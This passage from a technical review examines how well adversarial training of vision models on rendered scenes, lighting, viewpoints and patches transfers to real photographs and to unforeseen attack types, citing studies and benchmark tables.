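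It is also unclear why the networks trained on CIFAR-100 alone scored only 4.6%, against 1% for random guessing. Liu and colleagues don't report how these networks did on the same oranges under ordinary light, so part of the problem may have been the laboratory setting. If so, any renders of single oranges on plain backgrounds might have helped, whatever their lighting. This matters more for the 35.8 points gained from random lighting than for the 25.4 gained from the search, because both sets of renders used the same backgrounds and cameras.

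The two sets may also have covered different ranges of light, but the description of the steps is ambiguous. If each step moved the whole list of 147 coefficients a distance of 0.05, the search could travel at most 1.5, while a typical random shift had a length of $\sqrt{147/12} = 3.5$. The adversarial lights would then have stayed closer to the starting point and still been more useful for training. But if each coefficient moved by up to 0.05 per step, it could end up 1.5 from its starting value, three times the limit for random lighting, and the wider range might explain some of the gain.

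Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and ask for tests outside the laboratory. The experiment is good evidence that rendered lighting can improve accuracy on photographs of one kind of fruit, and suggestive evidence that searching for the lighting helps.

### Comparing renders with matching photographs

An agreement test checks whether a model that fails on a render also fails on a photograph of the same scene. Alcorn and colleagues started from photographs and built matching renders by hand. Leclerc and colleagues rendered scenes first, then recreated them in a real room and photographed the result.

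The researchers first built a 3D copy of a studio, including its materials and lighting. Some of the objects came from YCB, a public set of household items with 3D models, and the researchers bought and scanned others. A 3D scan records reflections as if they were painted on the surface, so the researchers adjusted the shine and roughness of the models by hand. Then 3DB rendered each object in many positions and tested ResNet-18 on the images.

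For each object, the researchers picked five renders that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five that it had mislabelled. They then photographed the real object in the same position, lining it up with a phone app that laid a translucent copy of the render over the camera view. ResNet-18 was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of the pairs of render and photo. Agreement tended to be higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for the hammer and the drill.

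Picking equal numbers of correct and incorrect renders makes the 85% easier to interpret. Suppose the result on a photograph had nothing to do with the result on its render, and ResNet-18 labelled a share $p$ of the photographs correctly. The expected agreement would be

$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12$$

whatever the value of $p$. The comparison is therefore between 85% and 50%. Without the equal split, a high figure could mean very little. A classifier that mislabels 97% of renders and 97% of photographs would agree with itself on 94% of pairs by chance.

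Even when a model's results on renders and matching photographs agree 85% of the time, a search of the simulator can miss most real failures. Suppose a model mislabels 20 of 1,000 renders, and the 85% rate holds for both correctly and incorrectly labelled renders. The model then mislabels 17 of the 20 photographs that match the mislabelled renders, and 147 of the other 980. Most of the failures found in the simulator would be real, but they would include only 17 of the 164 real failures. Training data made this way would leave out the errors that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

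The physical test covered changes of position and orientation in one room. Leclerc and colleagues also ran experiments in 3DB that they didn't repeat with photographs. In one, they filled a rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and ResNet-18 gave the same label for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Real mugs may well produce the same result, but the 85% from the physical test is little evidence of how accurately 3DB renders liquids.

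The *AdvScene* comparison of printed patches with their renders works in a similar way. In each of the seven places, Yuan and Zhang took about 305 photographs of an object, such as a stop sign, a laptop or a binder, with a patch attached. They estimated the camera position for every photograph and rendered the rebuilt scene from there. A vision transformer then labelled both images. Their measure compares the patch's success rate in a group of photographs, $s_{\text{photo}}$, with its success rate in the matching renders:

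$$\text{consistency} = 1 - |s_{\text{render}} - s_{\text{photo}}|$$

The patches worked in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of the renders, and this 0.7-point difference gives the 99.3% consistency. Unlike the 85% for 3DB, this figure doesn't measure whether each photograph agrees with its matching render. If a patch works in only the first of two photographs and only the second of the two matching renders, both rates are 50% and consistency is 100%, even though both pairs disagree.

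Success rates broken down by distance and viewing angle are more informative. The last column shows the alternative, pasting on a flat picture of the patch.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Rebuilt scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
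| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

Consistency averages 93.7% across the eight rows for the rebuilt scenes and 81.0% for the pasted patches. The rebuilt scenes are clearly better, but part of their 99.3% comes from errors that cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the rebuilt scenes considerably overstate the patches' success. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, and they base their main conclusions on the shorter distances. This is a severe limit for driving, because a car has to recognise a stop sign from much farther away than 3 metres.

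After this check, they used rebuilt scenes to measure how well a fixed patch works from different views. They took 59 scenes from CO3D's videos of objects and 28 with traffic signs from the Waymo driving data. For each scene, they optimised a patch for one view and left it unchanged while they rendered 2,457 views, varying nine camera settings such as distance, direction and zoom. The patches worked best near the original view and usually lost much of their effect as the camera moved away. Patches optimised without random changes of angle and size hardly worked from any other view. In two of the three kinds of attack, they subtracted the errors the model made on the same view without a patch, so that a difficult view didn't count as a successful attack.

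Both projects therefore support using renders to find errors, within the conditions they checked. Neither retrained a model on the images, so neither shows that adding such images to the training data makes a model more robust. A faithful simulator doesn't guarantee useful training, since a model can memorise the particular objects it contains. Liu and colleagues' renders seem to have helped even though they lacked shadows and shine, so a simulator may not need to be faithful to be useful.

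### The ratio of gains

One way to measure transfer is to divide the gain on photographs by the gain on renders. With $A$ for accuracy before and after the added training, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{A^{\text{photo}}_{\text{after}} - A^{\text{photo}}_{\text{before}}}{A^{\text{render}}_{\text{after}} - A^{\text{render}}_{\text{before}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the training helped equally on real images and renders, and 0 means it helped only on renders. The ratio can't be calculated for the orange experiment because Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on renders.

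VIAT, which trains on adversarial viewpoints, raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 50.63 points on rendered adversarial views of held-out objects and by 1.47 points on ObjectNet's photographs. The ratio of the gain on photographs to the gain on renders is $1.47/50.63 = 0.03$, so at face value about 97% of the gain did not transfer to real images. For training on random renders, the ratio is $0.10/24.54 = 0.004$.

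That conclusion would be too strong, because the ratio also depends on how many of the photographs show unusual viewpoints. Suppose that VIAT helps only with such viewpoints, and that it helps with them as much in photographs as in renders. If they make up a share $q$ of the photographs, the gain on the whole collection is

$$q \times 50.63$$

With $q = 0.03$, this comes to 1.5 points, almost exactly the gain on ObjectNet. That result could mean that the full gain carried over to 3% of the photographs, or that a tenth of it carried over to 30%. ObjectNet deliberately includes objects at odd angles, so 3% seems low, and transfer was probably incomplete. But an odd angle doesn't necessarily fool ResNet-50, and the published scores don't separate the photographs by viewpoint.

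The choice of renders matters, so the next table also shows the gains divided by VIAT's 10.81-point gain on ImageNet-V, whose renders come from an attack on a different network. All scores are in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*.

| Photographs | Gain in points | Ratio to new adversarial views | Ratio to ImageNet-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOWL | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
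| CO3D | 1.36 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| ObjectNet | 1.47 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| MIRO | 8.45 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

The ratio ranges from 0.01 to 0.78 for the same trained network. The high value for MIRO fits the viewpoint explanation, since its photographs show objects from all around. Dividing by the gain on adversarial views also makes the ratio a harsh measure of transfer. A search chose those views to be hard for each network, but the photographs were not selected this way, so the ratio compares a gain in average cases with a gain in bad ones.

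Finally, a network that is already accurate has little room to improve. On videos of real mugs, Ruan and colleagues report that VIAT raised accuracy from 97.67% to 99.07%. The ratio is again 0.03, but VIAT removed 60% of the errors here, compared with 2% on ObjectNet. Reporting both the ratio and the share of errors removed would distinguish these cases.

### Designing a convincing test

The ratio is much more useful if the photographs and renders show the same objects from the same viewpoints. Researchers could scan real objects that weren't used in training, then photograph and render each one from a fixed grid of viewpoints. This would combine the matched pairs of Leclerc and colleagues with a comparison before and after training. If accuracy at the difficult viewpoints rose from 40% to 70% on the renders and from 45% to 60% on the photographs, the ratio would be 15/30, or 0.5, and a shortage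 of unusual photographs couldn't explain the smaller gain on photographs.

The test photographs should match the condition the model was trained on. Testing a model trained on adversarial lighting requires photographs of objects under unusual light, taken from ordinary angles, and testing one trained on adversarial textures requires printing new patterns. Researchers should choose the photographs by viewpoint or lighting, not by whether the original model failed on them. If they keep only the failures, the original model scores 0% by construction, and almost any retrained model will look better.

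The control with random renders needs the same objects, number of images and limits on every scene parameter as the adversarial set. Without a control, the gain attributed to adversarial lighting in the orange experiment would have been 61 points instead of 25.

Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. VIAT scored 1.37 points higher on ObjectNet than training on random renders. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.71, so 1.37 could be partly luck. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.32, and a 1.37-point gain would be convincing. Papers should report the spread between runs as well as the average. Liu and colleagues report only the average for their five networks.

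Clean accuracy must be measured on ordinary photographs, both overall and for each class. The test also needs photographs of other classes in the trained condition, to detect a model that has only learned to give one answer more often. A set with 20 classes, five objects per class and 50 viewpoints per object would contain 5,000 photographs and take about 83 hours to shoot at one minute per photograph.

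## Whether robustness to one kind of attack extends to others

Even a careful test with photographs covers only the conditions that researchers chose to photograph. A detector that has learned to find cars from every side may still miss a car with an unfamiliar pattern on its doors, and an attacker who knows about the training will look for such a pattern. The remaining protection depends partly on how much the new attack differs from the one used in training.

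### Four distances

A model trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples can fail even against a second run of the same attack. The detector in *Adv3D* trained on one adversarial texture and did much worse against a second one made the same way.

A slightly harder test is whether robustness extends to a different search method over the same scene parameters. The results for scenes are encouraging so far. A ResNet-50 trained on viewpoints found by ViewFool did no worse on those found by GMVFool, and the VGG-16 that Jain and colleagues retrained resisted all three of their search methods. But the methods in each comparison are closely related.

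A search over other parameters of the same scene, such as the lighting, is farther from the viewpoint changes used in training. It counts as a different attack family by definition, though the object and the renderer stay the same. None of the experiments described so far includes such a test. It would be fairly easy to run, because VIAT's held-out objects are synthetic. Someone could light them with the 147 coefficients that Liu and colleagues used, then search for lighting that makes the network fail, both before and after VIAT.

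The largest change in attack type is from scene parameters to pixels, as when a model trained on adversarial poses is tested on altered pixels, or the reverse. The closest result comes from 2D photographs. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network on rotated and shifted images, and pixel noise then fooled it on all 1,000 test images.

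### Why robustness need not carry over

Suppose a classifier has to tell school buses from lorries and can use two cues. Paint colour is right 95% of the time in any pose, but an attacker can reverse it by painting buses like lorries and lorries like buses. The outline is right 90% of the time under any paint, but in odd poses it is no better than guessing.

| Cue | Ordinary view | Odd pose | Repainted |
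|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Outline | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Training on adversarial poses encourages a classifier to rely on colour, which is right 95% of the time in those poses, rather than outline, which is right 50% of the time. The classifier then scores 95% on new poses, so the training appears to have worked. If someone repaints the vehicles, however, its accuracy falls to 5%. A classifier that relied on outline before the training would have scored 90% on the repainted vehicles, so training against one attack can make a model more vulnerable to another.

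Training on both attacks leads the classifier to rely on outline, because outline's worst result is 50% and colour's is 5%. The classifier is then 45 points less accurate in odd poses than one that relies on colour. A more flexible classifier could use outline in ordinary poses and colour in odd ones, scoring 90% on repainted vehicles and 95% on vehicles in odd poses. But an attacker who repaints a bus and tips it over would reduce its accuracy to 5%.

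Real vehicles offer many more cues, and some may survive both attacks. The example shows only that robustness can fail to carry over.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for one artificial task it must fail. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first number is a strong feature, which usually matches the label. The others are weak features, which lean only slightly towards it:

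$$x_0=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $p_0$ is at least one half, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and the weak features vary independently. A spread-out attack may change every number by up to $2\eta$. A concentrated attack may change the numbers by 2 in total, divided up in any way. For every possible classifier, the error rates under the two attacks satisfy

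$$\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{spread}}+R_{\text{concentrated}}\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

A program that always answered $+1$ would do just as well.

For example, if $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, then $\eta=0.02$. For a positive input, the weak features add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. The spread-out attack lowers each weak feature by 0.04, so the average sum becomes −200 and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The concentrated attack can only lower the average sum from 200 to 198, which hardly affects accuracy, but it can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore vulnerable to the concentrated attack but not to the spread-out one.

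Combining the features doesn't help. Suppose the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak ones to $-1$. The input could be a positive example altered by the spread-out attack or a negative example altered by the concentrated attack. The two cases produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved a slightly weaker result for pixel noise and small rotations or shifts, which are closer to changes of viewpoint. They arranged the features in a grid, let the strong feature vary around $y$, and modelled a rotation or shift as moving that feature to one of $N$ positions. The average error is then at least $1/2$ minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. For shifts of up to three pixels each way, $N$ is 49.

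These proofs assume two classes, a single strong feature, and attacks just large enough to reverse one type of feature. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this task is much simpler than classifying real data. An image of a bus has many strong features, so the theorems don't rule out a classifier that resists both repainting and odd poses.

### Rotated photographs and pixel noise

Tramèr and Boneh found a milder form of the same trade-off when they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One attack changed each colour value by up to 4/255, and the other rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels.

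Training a network on pixel noise did little to protect it against rotations and shifts, and training on rotations and shifts did not protect it against noise. An ordinary network labelled none of the images correctly under noise and 5.9% under rotations and shifts. Training on noise raised these figures to 71.0% and about 9%. Training on rotations and shifts raised accuracy under those changes to about 83% but left accuracy under noise at zero.

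They then trained a network on both attacks, using whichever did more damage to each image. When the attacker also chose the more damaging attack for each image, the network labelled 65.7% of the images correctly, about 5 points below the 71.0% that a single network could have reached without a trade-off between the two. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could mix the attacks, such as by combining half the rotation with half the noise. Combining changes is even easier with 3D scenes, because one program sets the pose, the light and the paint.

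Their experiments on handwritten digits show how changing the search method can expose a false gain in robustness. They trained a network against attacks under three limits at once, on the largest change to any pixel, the sum of the changes and the sum of their squares. The network seemed to resist attacks found by following the gradient, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks found without it. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are zero, so a small increase has no effect and the calculated gradient is zero. A gradient search therefore can't detect that a larger increase would change the answer.

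A gradient-based search could miss a scene-trained network's errors in a similar way, for instance if the network's output stayed constant under small rotations and changed abruptly under larger ones. A test with a differentiable renderer should therefore also search without gradients, for example by random sampling or with an evolution strategy.

### Unforeseen attacks on photographs

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how far the robustness gained from pixel training extends to other attacks. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses six of these attacks to test networks trained against other attacks. The six attacks add fog, add snow, warp the photograph, cover it with patterned noise, alter its compressed form, and change its pixels within a limit on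 the total change.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers score each network relative to networks trained on the attack being tested. They add up the network's accuracy at six strengths of the attack, divide by the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained on that attack achieved, and multiply by 100. A network with half the accuracy of those networks scores 50. The table shows how the scores changed as the researchers allowed larger pixel changes in training, with pixel values measured from 0 to 255.

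| Largest change in training | Clean accuracy | Score on the training attack | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against pixel attacks of moderate strength tripled the network's score on attacks it had not been trained on, so robustness can extend to quite different changes. Beyond a certain strength, though, the network kept improving against the training attack while getting worse against the others. Choosing a network by its score on the training attack alone would therefore have meant picking one of the last two rows.

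Limiting the sum of squared changes worked better. The best network trained this way scored 50.7 on the six attacks and had a clean accuracy of 76.8%. It improved substantially on every attack except fog, a condition that driving systems need to handle.

A 2023 revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, under the same title, has a harder benchmark of eight attacks, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and shifted colour bands. It reports plain accuracy averaged over the attacks. People recognised 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the originals, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6% on the benchmark. Training on attacks with a limit on the largest change to any pixel raised this score to 10.0%, and training on attacks with a limit on the sum of squared changes raised it to 13.9%, but accuracy on the original images fell from 76.1% to 54.5% and 56.1% respectively.

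The highest score, 27.7%, came from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images without adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 86.1%. Scale and pretraining thus improved robustness more than training on pixel attacks did for ResNet-50. However, DINOv2's accuracy under pixel noise fell from 15.3% to zero when Kaufmann and colleagues used a stronger search. The eight benchmark attacks all use the weaker search, so the 27.7% may also be too high.

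There seem to be no published ImageNet-UA scores for models from 2025 or 2026, and current models may do better. Researchers still mostly compare robust classifiers under a single limit on pixel changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four such classifiers, all trained against changes of up to 4/255, and 17 more from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under the same limit. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is broader, covering 12 attacks under three pixel limits and a set of common image corruptions.

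ImageNet-UA's attacks all alter an existing photograph. Its snow attack, for example, overlays snow on the image, and none of its attacks can change the viewpoint to show the underside of a bus. A high score would therefore be only indirect evidence of robustness to adversarial 3D scenes, and none of the scene-training experiments described so far reports one.

### From pixels to stickers

The same question matters for physical attacks, because the standard defence is to train against pixel changes, and an attacker in the street is more likely to use a sticker. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested networks trained this way against two physical attacks. They simulated both on digital images, which slightly favours the attacker because the pattern doesn't have to survive printing or a change of viewpoint.

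In the first test, a network identified ten people from photographs of their faces. The attacker could choose the colours inside a pair of eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the image. The best pixel-trained network, which had trained on changes of up to 8 out of 255, identified fewer than 40% of the faces under strong attacks. Its accuracy without an attack was below 70%, about 20 points lower than the original network's. Randomised smoothing over noisy copies of each image did worse, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often almost zero.

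In the other test, the attacker put stickers on 40 stop signs. Most pixel-trained networks did only slightly better than the original, and the best stayed below 50% under stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing did better, at slightly above 60%, but that was still nearly 40 points lower than on clean images. With only 40 signs, each one changes the score by 2.5 points, so small differences between networks mean little. The defences also ranked differently in the two tests, so it is risky to rely on one physical test.

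The networks were much more robust to the pixel attacks they had trained on. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training worked but prepared the networks for the wrong attack. Noise spreads a small change over the whole image, whereas a sticker makes a large change in one place. The spread-out and concentrated attacks in the theorem differ in a similar way, although the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs.

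Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train networks on a more general version of the physical attacks. A search chooses where in the image to place a small rectangle and what colours to fill it with. They report that networks trained this way are highly robust to both the eyeglasses and the stickers, although neither is a rectangle. The training and test attacks both hide a small part of the image. Researchers who use scenes could similarly train on surface patches of many shapes and positions instead of one complete car texture.

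### Training on several families at once

The direct defense against an attacker who can switch attack families is to train on more families, but the computation grows in proportion. If one search takes ten steps, a training step needs 11 passes through the network with one family, 21 with two and 51 with five. Tramèr and Boneh found that joint training usually added 5 to 10 points of error on each attack, compared with networks trained on that attack alone. There are also many families to cover. Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on visual perception in their survey of embodied AI, 14 of them physical.

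The evidence is mixed on whether joint training also helps against attacks left out of it. Kang and colleagues found that joint training on two pixel limits took twice the computation and raised the best average score on the six other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger gain on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark with the Meta Noise Generator, which learns what noise to add during training so that the network resists several pixel limits.

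| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| Limit on the largest change | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| Limit on the sum of squares | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| Several limits, Meta Noise Generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| Limit on the largest change, plus PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Limit on the largest change, 50 million generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |

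The Meta Noise Generator's result is about 5 points higher than that of the better of the two single-limit networks in the table. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the result as a rise from 21.4%, but that baseline is much weaker than either single-limit network.

The networks in the last two rows were trained on more varied images. Adding PixMix, an augmentation method that varies the training images without searching for errors, improved both clean accuracy and accuracy on unforeseen attacks. The network trained on 50 million generated images used only one attack family, yet it matched the Meta Noise Generator on unforeseen attacks and had higher clean accuracy. More varied images may therefore improve accuracy on unforeseen attacks as much as more attack families do, though making and training on 50 million images also takes a great deal of computation. For a team with a renderer, this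 suggests mixing random renders with adversarial ones.

In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter also trained networks on several pixel limits at once. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews several approaches, including theirs, and concludes that the gains from all of them remain limited. It adds that larger models and combinations of models take too much computation for practical use.

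In text models, robustness to one kind of attack can transfer unevenly to others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training on swapped words reliably helped against other word swaps, but often had little effect on robustness to inserted passages or even reduced it. Training on inserted passages usually transferred less well to word swaps, though for one type of model it transferred better than a standard gradient-based method. These differences make it hard to predict from one experiment whether training on one kind of attack will help against another.

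A scene search can cover several families by varying all their parameters at once. Venkatesh and colleagues did this with traffic signs, and their best network was much less accurate when the search could change 17 parameters instead of 7. Adding parameters gives the attacker more combinations and makes the worst combination harder to find during training.

### Limits based on perceived similarity

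Another approach is to replace the list of families with a general limit on how different two images may look to a person. In perceptual adversarial training, proposed by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi in 2020, the search may change an image in any way that stays within that limit. A program estimates the perceived difference from the internal values of an image classifier. With $h(x)$ for those values, the allowed images are roughly

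$$\{x' : \|h(x')-h(x)\|\le\epsilon\}$$

A slight warp and a slight change of colour can both count as attacks, though they change pixels in quite different ways. The method should therefore prepare a network for attacks that nobody has listed.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes against eight unforeseen attacks. Ordinary training gave 3.2% accuracy on these attacks and 88.7% on clean images. The best pixel-based adversarial training, which limited the sum of squared pixel changes, gave 25.0% and 71.6%, and perceptual training gave 26.2% and 75.0%. Perceptual training did slightly better than pixel-based training on both measures, but its clean accuracy was still almost 14 points lower than with ordinary training. A variant of perceptual training that also discourages variation in the network's high-level features raised accuracy on the unforeseen attacks to 29.5%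 but lowered clean accuracy to 69.4%.

The perceptual limit is a poor match for scenes. The front and back of a bus look very different, so a small limit would rule out most changes of viewpoint even though the label stays correct. A limit large enough to allow them might also let the search turn the bus into a lorry. The method could still help with changes in surface pattern or mild changes in lighting, where the picture as a whole stays similar.

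### Taking a second look

A robot with a movable camera can also respond to a suspicious image by looking from somewhere else. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, train a system to do this. One network combines the current image with a running summary of the earlier ones and predicts what is in the scene. Another uses the summary to choose the next camera movement. With $o_t$ for the image at step $t$, $b_t$ for the summary and $a_t$ for the movement, each step is

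$$(\hat y_t,\,b_t)=f(o_t,\,b_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t)$$

An earlier version chose each movement only to reduce uncertainty in the next image and often returned to views it had already tried. The new version learns by trial and error to get good results over several steps, so it doesn't need a differentiable renderer.

The training rewards both correct predictions and low uncertainty. Rewarding low uncertainty alone would be a mistake, because an attack can make the system confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a patch makes the system 99% sure that a bus is a lorry, while a view from the side gives 60% for "bus" and 40% for "lorry". The entropy is 0.06 in the patched view and 0.67 in the side view, so a system trained only to reduce entropy would learn to choose the patched view. The prediction loss is 4.6 in the patched view and 0.5 in the side view, so including it in training favours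 the side view. In use there are no correct labels, and the system has to rely on the movements it has learned.

Yang and colleagues prepare a varied set of patches in advance, using several attack methods, so that they don't have to search for new ones at every training step. They report that the system reduces attack success by 95% across a range of tasks, so a 60% success rate would fall to 3%. They also report that ordinary accuracy stays the same or improves, and that the defence works against patches from attack methods not used in training and against attackers who adapt to it.

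These attacks are new ways of making patches, so the result is better evidence that robustness transfers between search methods than that it transfers to another family of attacks. The defence depends on the patch losing its effect when the camera moves. In Yuan and Zhang's photographs, the patch lost its effect at steep angles within a metre, but not at 1 to 3 metres. A pattern that covers the whole object is harder to avoid by moving the camera, and the shoe that Yao and colleagues optimised fooled a classifier from every viewpoint they tested.

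The second look also takes time and space. A robot at a table can move its camera before it picks up a mug. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second and can't drive around a stop sign to check it. The car gets new images as it approaches the sign, but mostly from the same direction. A fixed security camera would need a second camera in another place.

### When the danger is an accident

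Much of this matters less if nobody is trying to fool the system. An attacker will look for the paint that reverses the colour cue, but such paint will appear in ordinary traffic only by chance. If one vehicle in 1,000 has it, the pose-trained classifier's average accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9%. Training on odd poses may be well worthwhile for a car that has to recognise an overturned bus, even if the classifier fails against deliberate camouflage.

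Kaufmann and colleagues' results support treating the two problems separately. They tested ResNet-50 on both random versions of their attacks and versions optimised to cause errors.

| Training | Accuracy on random versions | Accuracy on optimised versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix, random image augmentation | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, blending pairs of images | 59.9% | 4.8% |
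| Pixel attacks, limit on the largest change | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| Pixel attacks, limit on the sum of squares | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Pixel training protected best against an attacker but gave the lowest accuracy on random changes. Most of that loss seems to come from pixel training lowering clean accuracy, since the two pixel-trained networks kept 75% and 77% of their clean accuracy under random changes, compared with 73% for the ordinary network. Training on adversarial viewpoints hardly lowered clean accuracy in the VIAT experiments, so training on adversarial scenes may avoid the loss.

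A defence against accidents still has to work outside its training conditions, because real weather and damage can go beyond what a simulator covers. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model that does better under one degree of change can lose that advantage when the same change becomes only slightly stronger. A detector trained on light fog therefore needs testing in thick fog too. The paper also found that further training on the changes a model is sensitive to can significantly improve its general robustness.
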